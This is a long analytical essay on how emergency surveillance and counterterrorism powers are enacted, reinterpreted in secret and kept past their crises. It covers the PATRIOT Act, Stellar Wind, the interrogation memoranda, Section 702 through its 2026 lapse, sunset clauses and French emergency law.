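Time pressure also helps whoever already has a draft. Writing a surveillance law means amending several technical statutes at once, and the Justice Department had the lawyers and a list of the changes it wanted. Both chambers started from the department's text, so members spent weeks bargaining over which parts to remove. Leahy told the Senate that none of the bill's sponsors would have written it that way if they had not needed to compromise.

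That speech is in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001). On 12 October, the White House said in *H.R. 2975* (2001) that the House bill contained "virtually all" of the administration's proposals in some form.

A ready draft can also draw attention away from the weaknesses an attack has exposed. The hijackers had boarded airliners, and several had overstayed their visas. On 12 October, members of both parties complained that the House had not yet acted on airport screening and that the bill before them did little about visas. The Senate had unanimously passed its version of an aviation security bill the night before, but the legislation stalled in the House because some Republicans objected to making screeners federal employees. A prepared proposal can therefore still be delayed if an organised group opposes it.

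### Panic or reasonable caution

The haste is easier to defend given what people knew at the time. Nobody could be sure how many more attackers were in the country. A man in Florida died of anthrax on 5 October, and anthrax sent to the Capitol closed House offices between the first and last House votes. Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat who supported the replacement bill, argued that terrorists with biological or chemical weapons could kill millions. He overstated what was known about those weapons, but even a small chance of such an attack would justify some loss of liberty.

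Public opinion was partly consistent with this defence, because people reacted as sensible people might. They gave more power to a government they trusted, distinguished between measures, and became less willing to give up freedoms as time passed without another attack at home.

Prejudice also played a part. Godefroidt found that terrorism had a correlation of 0.153 with hostility towards groups closely associated with the attackers. The correlation was still 0.087 for groups with no such association, even though an attack by al-Qaeda, for example, is no evidence of danger from an unrelated minority.

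Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for Congress. It can justify acting quickly, but a legislator who knows that a threat is serious still does not know whether an unread clause will reduce it. DeFazio offered to vote on the Sunday or at 7 a.m. on the Monday, and since the bill took another two weeks to become law, waiting a weekend would have done little harm. Uncertainty also favours short time limits, because Congress would know more about the threat in two years, so the committee's bill was more reasonable on that point.

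### Procedural brakes

The House already had a rule against this kind of rush. It could not take up the terms of debate for a bill on the day the Rules Committee reported them unless two-thirds of members voting agreed. But a simple majority could waive that requirement through a separate resolution, so the rule gave little protection when the majority wanted to move quickly. The leadership used such a resolution. According to the Congressional Record, it passed 216 to 205, far short of the 281 votes that two-thirds would have required.

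A firmer rule might not have changed the outcome. Members had 12 days between the two House votes, and opposition fell from 79 to 66, perhaps partly because the final text had a shorter time limit. The House held the final vote under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill easily won. Careful committee work had a more visible effect, since the time limit in the final Act began there.

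British experience suggests that a longer delay between an attack and a vote can affect the outcome. In November 1974 Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Four months after the attacks, the House of Commons rejected this by 322 votes to 291 and settled on 28 days, still double the existing limit. Fear had had time to fade, but the Iraq war had also damaged trust in Blair, so the delay may not fully explain the defeat.

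Mandatory later review lets legislators reconsider emergency powers once the emergency has passed, but it works only if they can find out how officials have used those powers. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in March 2006, the administration insisted on keeping its powers intact but supplied almost none of the details needed to assess them, according to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*. By then the Act had been in force for more than four years, but the executive branch held most of the evidence of how it had been used.

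## How governments reinterpret the law in secret

On 4 October 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications without the court orders that FISA required. Congress was still debating how far to loosen FISA in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Bush signed three weeks later. The NSA programme, code-named Stellar Wind, rested on a legal opinion that most government lawyers were not allowed to read. Officials who reinterpret a statute in secret can avoid asking Congress to change it, as long as they find a lawyer willing to approve their interpretation.

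### Stellar Wind, 2001 to 2008

The NSA collected the contents of calls and emails that crossed the American border if it believed that one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. President Bush renewed his authorisation about every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how each renewal drew on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. These memoranda did not address whether the programme was legal. Until 2005 they were written by the CIA, which the inspectors general noted also received intelligence from the programme.

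FISA made unauthorised intelligence wiretapping a crime, and Congress had called FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance. John Yoo, of the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions bind the executive branch, addressed these restrictions in a memorandum of 2 November 2001, a month after the programme began. He argued that the Constitution lets the president, as commander-in-chief, wiretap without a warrant to defend the country, and that FISA should not be read to restrict this power unless Congress had clearly said so.

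When a statute has two plausible readings, lawyers often choose the one that avoids a constitutional conflict, but FISA's phrase "exclusive means" is hard to read in two ways. FISA even had a wartime rule, which Yoo's memorandum did not mention, that allowed warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declared war.

Few people could have pointed this out. Yoo was the only lawyer in his office who knew about the programme. Until he left in May 2003, the only other Justice Department officials outside the FBI who knew were Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, who handled applications to the FISA court. The presiding judge was the only member of that court who knew. The White House briefed a few leaders in Congress but did not let them consult their staff. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying he could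 not properly evaluate what he had heard, and kept a sealed copy.

After Yoo left, Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, and his colleague Patrick Philbin reviewed his work. They concluded that Yoo had misdescribed parts of the programme and that the law did not support all of it. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the next renewal. Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature. Comey got there first, and Ashcroft refused to sign.

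Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature instead. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller and gave way. He soon stopped the collection they objected to most, the bulk gathering of internet metadata. By July the FISA court's presiding judge had approved that collection under a different provision of FISA. The officials had forced the president to find a better legal basis, but the NSA was without the data for only about four months.

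The public learned about the wiretapping on 16 December 2005 from the *New York Times*, which had held the story for about a year after government officials asked it not to publish. Bush confirmed the part the newspaper had described. In January 2006 the Justice Department published a 42-page defence that relied mainly on the new argument that Congress had implicitly allowed the wiretaps in September 2001 when it authorised force against those responsible for the attacks.

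Congress legalised much of the programme in two steps. The Protect America Act of August 2007 was a six-month stopgap. In July 2008 the FISA Amendments Act created Section 702, under which the court reviews the government's procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes the purpose of Section 702 as retroactive legalisation. That description fits the telephone companies best, because the 2008 Act protected them from lawsuits over their past help. The Act mainly gave officials a new power for the future.

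The government did have a real problem, because foreigners abroad increasingly sent messages through American cables and servers, where FISA could require a court order to intercept them. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that this gave targets with no other American connection far more protection than Congress had intended. But the government could have asked for a fix in October 2001, when Congress was already rewriting FISA.

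The 2008 Act also ordered the review by the inspectors general. They interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, the former CIA director George Tenet and Cheney's aide David Addington refused to speak to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). The inspectors general found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear.

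### How "relevant" came to mean everything

The FISA court gave Stellar Wind's collection of telephone records a new legal basis in May 2006, when it approved the collection under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. That section required the FBI to have reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation.

The government reasoned that analysts could find terrorists' calls among everyone else's only by comparing a suspect's number with the whole collection. It concluded that the whole collection was relevant, even though almost none of the individual records were. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of terrorist links, but they could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps. If each person had called 40 others, a single suspect would lead to more than 65,000 numbers.

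This argument has no obvious limit, since medical, bank and travel records would also be more useful to investigators if the government held all of them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter surveillance rules, told Mother Jones that the argument was "not a plausible interpretation of the law" (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, though many members did not know about this reading. In May 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall tried to warn them without disclosing classified information. According to Privacy SOS's *What's secret stays secret*, Udall predicted that Americans who found out "will be stunned and they will be angry". The public learned of it in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order that had been issued to the telephone company Verizon. The programme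 covered all the major telephone companies and had run in secret for nearly a decade, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued to stop it.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges noted that the statute required records to be relevant to an investigation, whereas the government was storing them in case they became useful to a future one. The government replied that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the section twice. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that legislators cannot endorse an interpretation that they and the public have had no real chance to debate. It did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it left the next step to Congress.

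FISA court judges, who heard only from the government, had approved the same programme dozens of times over nine years. The appeals court also heard from an opponent of the programme, though it had no more expertise in surveillance than the FISA judges.

The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed a month later, ended the bulk collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a "specific selection term", such as a person or account. The NSA could follow a target's chain of contacts for two steps instead of three. It still received more than 151 million call records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because companies had sent data that the agency had no right to hold, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the power.

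### The interrogation memoranda

The Office of Legal Counsel treated the law against torture in the same way. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials abroad to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed a memorandum that Yoo had helped to write. They argued that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death. They took this standard from a statute on health benefits, where Congress had used similar words to describe a medical emergency. They also argued that the ban would be unconstitutional if it restricted interrogations the president had ordered in wartime.

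A second memorandum of the same date approved ten techniques for use on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, which makes the victim feel that he is drowning. CIA interrogators used it on him at least 83 times that month.

The first memorandum leaked in June 2004, soon after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Goldsmith withdrew it that month. In December the office published a replacement that dropped the organ-failure standard, but stated in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard. The office had therefore publicly retracted its reasoning, while the government still considered the methods lawful. In January 2009 Barack Obama barred officials from relying on these opinions.

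The memoranda still protected the people who had relied on them, because Obama's Justice Department declined to prosecute interrogators who had followed the office's advice in good faith. The department's ethics investigators found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled them in 2010 and concluded that the two men had shown poor judgement. A legal opinion can therefore protect the people who rely on it even if nobody defends its reasoning afterwards.

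### Searches that nobody logged

Section 702 forbids the government to target Americans, but agencies can query the messages they have already collected, which means searching them for an American's name, telephone number or email address. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the rules. Before searching for an American, an FBI agent must write down specific facts showing why the search is likely to find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or lawyer must approve the search, except where life or safety is at risk. The FBI must record the search term, and the Justice Department audits each search afterwards.

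All of these safeguards depend on what counts as a query. The FBI had a tool that let agents pick people from a menu of those who had communicated with a foreign target, and then read their messages. At first the FBI did not treat this as a new query, even though picking an American from the menu gave the agent that person's messages, just as typing the name would. On the most sympathetic view, the agent was only sorting results, as one might sort an inbox by sender.

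The Justice Department eventually agreed that these choices were queries, but by then it had no records showing whether they had followed the rules. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025.

On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The ruling is still classified, so the public knows it only through journalists, senators and a few official statements. The *New York Times* reported that the court had ordered agencies to rebuild the tools because narrowing results to one American amounts to searching for that American. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) could not confirm this, but quoted talking points in which the government acknowledged that the court thought the tools "could present deficiencies". The Justice Department has appealed.

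The filters also make the official statistics hard to trust. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which favours the programme, cites an oversight board's staff report that FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5 per cent of searches followed the rules. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) objects that neither the counts nor the audits included searches made through filters. Searches probably did fall sharply, since new approval rules discourage casual ones, but the compliance rate covers only the searches that agents logged.

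Federal law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September 2026, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. The year before, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released the court's March opinion two days before the deadline (ODNI, 2025). This time it published nothing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the ruling by 15 May, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche told senators in July that he expected to meet the legal deadline. A pending appeal might explain why the government withheld the full text, but not why it failed to publish a summary.

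Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the March ruling lets collection continue until March 2027. EPIC, which sued for the ruling on 24 November, calls it the only legal document keeping the programme in operation. Wyden has warned of another secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. According to Mother Jones, this concerns a different classified opinion. His 2011 warning proved correct, which is a reason to take this one seriously, but outsiders cannot check it.

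### Language models and the query

The agencies had already narrowed the meaning of "query" in another way, this time with the court's approval. In 2023 the NSA excluded automated "processing" from the term. A machine may label, select and organise intercepted messages without following the query rules, as long as it does not show them to a person or act on them itself. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst submits a query. The judges reasoned that people lose privacy when someone retrieves or uses their messages, not when a computer indexes them. They would treat a program differently if it put an American on a no-fly list by itself.

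*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends this line and suggests that the secret tools probably resemble a search engine built on a language model. Such a system turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can find messages on a subject even if they share no words with the request. The published documents do not confirm that the agencies' tools work this way.

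Rules written for typed search terms are hard to apply to language models. An analyst might ask a model who in a foreign target's messages helped to organise a protest. The answer may name several Americans, even though the analyst typed none of their names. If the analyst then asks what one of them wrote, the effect is the same as with the FBI's menu. Under the court's reported reasoning, that follow-up question would be a query, but the agency would have to design its software to record it as one.

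The rules also require a factual reason before each search. The *Texas Law Review* note argues that current models probably cannot supply one without first reading the protected messages, so a human analyst must start every query. An analyst could meet this requirement with a single justified query, after which a model could read thousands of messages and choose what the analyst sees.

Models also remove a practical limit on surveillance that was never written into statute. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Salon that someone once had to read and analyse all this material. An agency with a few hundred analysts had to choose whom to look at, and now it has less need to. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that the technology is eroding the safeguards for Americans' civil liberties. It could also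 strengthen them, because software can log every message a model opens, which no one can do for a human reader. Those logs would help an auditor only if the rules required a justification for each message opened.

### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that officials who believe a catastrophe demands an illegal act should commit it, admit it publicly and accept the consequences, rather than have lawyers stretch the law to cover it. Legislators, prosecutors, jurors and voters would then decide whether to ratify the act or punish it. Gross feared that if lawyers stretched the law in an emergency, later governments could keep using the new interpretation. In 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without the approval of Congress, then asked Congress to ratify the decision, which it did.

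Gross's proposal is attractive because the law keeps its meaning and because officials, who do not know whether the public will forgive them, have a reason not to break it unless they think the need is overwhelming.

The same uncertainty makes the proposal unrealistic. An official who can get a secret memorandum from a government lawyer has little reason to confess to a crime. The public is not a reliable judge soon after an attack, especially if the people harmed are foreigners or an unpopular minority. Ratification can also turn an exception into a permanent power. Congress came close to ratifying Stellar Wind in 2008 when it enacted Section 702.

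The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects on principle that Gross gives up on governing emergencies by law. FISA offers some support for Dyzenhaus's view that legislators can plan for emergencies. It let the Attorney General approve urgent wiretaps before applying to the court, and in December 2001 Congress extended the deadline for applying from 24 to 72 hours.

Gross's model suits a single act better than a surveillance programme that runs for years and loses value if its targets learn about it. But the government could have described the general power it wanted without naming targets or methods, as it did when it sought Section 702.

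### Publication, outside advocates and leaks

The USA FREEDOM Act was meant to make it harder to interpret the law in secret. It required the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release and created a panel of outside advocates who can argue against the government before the court.

A 2016 Brennan Center report found that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders the court issued from 2003 to 2013 were still secret, according to The Intercept (2016). James Boasberg, who once presided over the court, said in 2026 that it now publishes more of its opinions than before, according to Law360. But the executive branch controls their release, and the missed deadline of September 2026 brought no automatic penalty. The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see the opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021, with Justices Neil Gorsuch,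 a conservative, and Sonia Sotomayor, a liberal, dissenting, according to Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*.

Outside advocates have had some success. They took part in a case about intelligence on drug trafficking, in which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled in February 2025 that the procedures did not protect Americans well enough to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy credits an advocate with persuading the court to limit when the NSA may reveal Americans' identities while vetting travellers, but complains that the limits may go too far. Advocates can challenge only practices the court knows about, however, and Justice Department overseers, rather than advocates, learned of the FBI's menu tool in August 2024.

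Much of what the public knows about these interpretations therefore comes from leaks. They exposed the organ-failure memorandum after almost two years, the warrantless wiretapping after four and the bulk collection under Section 215 after seven. The leakers took large risks. Snowden faces espionage charges and lives in Russia. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who tipped off the *New York Times* about the wiretapping, spent years under investigation before prosecutors dropped the case. Snowden also disclosed operations against foreign governments. Those disclosures had little to do with Americans' rights and gave the governments useful information.

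A leak may also reveal that a ruling exists but not what it requires. The *New York Times* reported the March 2026 ruling within 23 days, but without its text, nobody outside the government can tell whether the agencies have rebuilt their filters as the court ordered.

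## Why temporary powers persist, and what sunset clauses do

Congress put an expiry date on several PATRIOT Act powers in 2001 and on Section 702 in 2008. Legislators add such dates, known as sunset clauses, because crisis powers often outlast the crisis. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 had the words "Temporary Provisions" in its title and needed regular renewal. Parliament kept it in force, in successive versions, until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it.

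### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government expanded sharply in each war or depression and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs wrote mainly about economic controls, such as the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president regulate financial dealings in wartime. In March 1933, more than 14 years after the armistice, Franklin Roosevelt used the act to close every bank in the country.

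One reason temporary powers persist is that agencies created in a crisis outlast it. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the September 11 attacks. It now has tens of thousands of employees, contractors who sell it equipment, and officials who can tell Congress what might go wrong without it. The travellers who queue at its checkpoints have no comparable organisation to represent them.

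People also get used to new powers. Higgs gave this much weight, arguing that living under wartime controls changed Americans' views of what government could properly do. An American born after 2001 has never known airports without federal security checks. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because Americans became less willing to give up freedoms in the years after 2001, while most of the new surveillance powers stayed in force.

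Fear of blame helps explain that gap, because it discourages legislators from repealing a power just as it discouraged them from opposing it.

Governments sometimes give powers up. In 1950, three months into the Korean War, Congress authorised the emergency detention of people who might commit espionage or sabotage. It repealed that law in 1971 after Japanese Americans campaigned against it. No president had ever used the power, so no agency depended on it.

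### A simple model

Suppose each shock adds restrictions of size a, and a share k of all restrictions in force survives until the next shock. The level of restrictions is a after the first shock, a + ka after the second and a + ka + k²a after the third. After n shocks it is a(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k), provided k is less than 1. As the shocks continue, the level approaches a ceiling of a/(1 − k). The table uses a = 10, in arbitrary units.

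| Share that survives (k) | After 1 shock | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |

Even if half of the restrictions disappear between shocks, the level doubles before it settles. If nine-tenths survive, it rises tenfold. Cutting the surviving share, k, from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the ceiling, the same effect as halving the size of every crisis response.

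Sunset clauses are meant to lower k, but they may also raise a, because reluctant legislators will accept a broader power if they expect it to end. Suppose sunset clauses make each new law 50% broader, raising a from 10 to 15. If they also cut k from 0.9 to 0.5, the ceiling falls from 100 to 30. But if legislatures renew nearly everything and k falls only to 0.88, the ceiling rises from 100 to 125.

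The model is only an illustration. Powers as different as wiretapping and detention can't be added together because they have no common unit, and k surely varies with the power and with the time between shocks.

### How a sunset clause reverses the default

Ending a permanent power requires a new law, which both houses of Congress must pass and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. A power with a sunset clause expires unless a law passed the same way renews it. Either house, or a president whose veto is not overridden, can therefore end the power by blocking renewal, whereas without the clause they could keep it in place by blocking repeal.

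Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for collecting telephone records in bulk, shows the difference a sunset clause can make. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to proceed. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and by then a federal appeals court had ruled that it did not authorise the programme. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew it unchanged but could not get the votes. The power lapsed for almost two days before the Senate passed a similar reform, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 67 to 32. The court ruling mattered too, but without the sunset McConnell could have kept the existing law by doing nothing.

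### What happened to the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers

Sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. On 16 December, the day the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping, supporters of a renewal bill failed to get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Congress passed two short extensions, and in March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. Critics won modest concessions, such as a clearer right for recipients of Section 215 orders to challenge them in court.

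Congress gave the other two provisions, Section 215 and roving wiretaps for intelligence cases, new expiry dates, which it extended several times. They lapsed on 15 March 2020, along with a 2004 power to wiretap foreign terrorism suspects who have no known tie to a group. The House had passed a renewal, but the Senate added stronger protections in May, President Donald Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. More than six years later, Congress has not restored the powers, though they still apply to investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the lapse.

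Of the 16 provisions, 14 survived, so k is about 0.88 if each counts equally. This is a crude measure, since Section 215 mattered far more than most of the others. The share is higher if it includes the many parts of the Act that never had an expiry date.

### Section 702 from 2012 to 2024

Congress has amended Section 702 mainly when renewing it, and each renewal has set a new expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). House support for renewal has fallen since 2012, though not steadily.

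| Year | House vote | Share in favour | New term | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 301–118 | 72% | 5 years | None |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 61% | 6 years | Rules for searching the collected data; limits on collecting messages that only mention a target |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 65% | 2 years | Stricter approval of FBI searches; more companies and subjects covered |
| 2026 | 235–191 | 55% | 3 years (Senate declined to take up the bill) | Lawyers to approve FBI searches; monthly reviews; criminal penalties |

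The 2024 renewal of Section 702 restricted the power in some ways and expanded it in others. The Act banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required senior approval before FBI agents searched for politicians or journalists. It also added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and extended the duty to cooperate to many businesses with access to communications equipment. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *House passes 2-year extension of Section 702*. House leaders had revived the bill after an earlier defeat by cutting its term from five years to two, the shortest renewal Congress had ever accepted, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*.

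The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose somewhat in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). These counts leave out searches made through filtering tools. More than half of the fall came in 2023, before the Act passed. An approaching expiry date can give an agency a reason to reform itself before Congress votes, although the FBI was also responding to criticism from the surveillance court.

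### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire again on 20 April 2026. Republican rebels defeated extensions of five years and 18 months in the House that month, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Congress then extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. The bill had no warrant requirement, and the House allowed no amendments. It would also ban the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which could make it harder to pass in the Senate, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026).

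Congress then passed a 45-day extension, after Senator Ron Wyden secured a deal for the government to declassify the secret March opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The government did not release the opinion. The law's approaching expiration date had given Wyden the bargaining power to obtain the promise, but the Senate could not enforce it.

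Trump then gave Democrats a new reason to refuse by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The choice turned centrist Democrats against renewal, according to *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (Sledge, 2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. Seven Republicans voted to block the debate, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026). The House rejected even a three-week extension by 218 to 198, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* (Locke Step), a pseudonymous newsletter. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

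The surveillance continued because Congress had provided in 2008 that court orders and instructions to companies would stay in effect until their own expiry dates, even if the statute lapsed. The court's March 2026 approval therefore allows collection until 17 March 2027. A sunset clause can also end safeguards. The lapse repealed sections that required an individual court order before the government targeted Americans abroad, because they were in the same part of FISA.

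Supporters of renewal feared that companies would stop cooperating. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said communications providers had told Congress in 2024 that a court certification alone would not be enough for them, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the law gives companies little excuse to refuse. The transition rules preserve their protection from lawsuits and let the court hold them in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). After an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the same court ruled that it could still enforce instructions issued under that law.

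In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* His testimony is good evidence against the warnings that collection would "go dark" in June, but weak evidence about whether the country needs Section 702, because the agencies were still using almost all of the same powers.

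A real test would come if the court's authorisation ran out, because the government would then generally need an individual order, under FISA's original probable-cause test, for each foreign target whose messages it collected from American companies. The agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, nearly 350 times the number of applications the court approved in 2000. Most of the surveillance would have to stop or move to another legal basis.

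On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify other ways to collect the intelligence, and asked for a draft executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Presidents can lawfully order much surveillance abroad without FISA, but an order that covered collection inside the United States would revive the claim of presidential power behind Stellar Wind.

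### The position in December 2026

Congress had still not renewed Section 702 in early December. The midterm elections had given Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, and supporters of renewal in both parties wanted to pass it before then. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal in early 2027 would be "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

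Warner said the only way to renew the law in 2026 was to attach it to another bill. The main candidate was the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades and which had already carried a short extension of Section 702 in December 2023. Attaching a renewal to such a bill undoes much of what a sunset clause achieves. A member who wants the power to end, or wants a warrant requirement, can no longer vote against renewal without also voting against the defence bill.

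Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to act by 9 December, according to Locke Step. Supporters argued that a later renewal might leave officials too little time to get new court orders before March. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that filing an application extends the existing orders until the court rules. If she is right, officials have more time than the deadline suggests, and the push to act by December is mainly about which Congress writes the law.

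The plan faced obstacles. As of late October neither chamber's version of the defence bill included Section 702, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed adding it. Disputes over the war with Iran and its cost also endangered the defence bill, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a single package that could combine the defence bill with government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. He was still negotiating the package's contents, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026).

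### How France made its emergency powers ordinary

On the night of 13 November 2015, as jihadist gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. Under a 1955 law, a state of emergency lasts 12 days unless parliament passes a law extending it for a fixed period. The National Assembly approved the first extension, for three months, by 551 votes to 6. The police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

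The French parliament extended the emergency six times. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, said that most of its benefits already seemed to be in the past. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that he would let it end at the renewal deadline later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. In response, parliament extended the emergency within a week for another six months, with the Assembly voting 489 to 26 in favour.

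Emmanuel Macron, who succeeded Hollande in 2017, ended the emergency on 1 November that year. Two days earlier he had signed a law that put modified versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. It let officials close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict suspects' movements and have their homes searched.

The new versions were narrower. They applied only to terrorism, whereas under the emergency the government had put climate activists under house arrest during the 2015 Paris climate summit. A judge now had to approve each search, and a suspect under restrictions could move around at least one municipality. The law restored some of the protection lost under the emergency, but it was still a rollback from French law before the attacks. The four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

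After France ended its state of emergency, much of what the emergency had allowed continued under other legislation, with votes on renewal becoming less frequent and then stopping. Someone counting only whether emergencies end would still class France as a success for time limits. Legislators who use sunset clauses therefore need to watch for permanent replacements as well as renewals.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

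The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of sunset in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could use emergency powers for a week or two without legislative approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for about two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and all later ones 80 per cent. Each increase would let a smaller minority end the emergency, giving the government a reason to stay on good terms with its opponents. South Africa's constitution similarly requires a majority for the first extension and 60 per cent for later ones.

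Ackerman designed the scheme for brief emergencies, but past votes give a rough idea of its effects. If Section 702 had needed a majority in 2008, 60 per cent in 2012 and 70 per cent in 2018, it would have ended in 2018, when 61 per cent of the House supported it. The French extension after Nice would have passed with 95 per cent. Rising thresholds would therefore have ended a power that had divided legislators for years, but would not have stopped them from extending one when a new attack united them.

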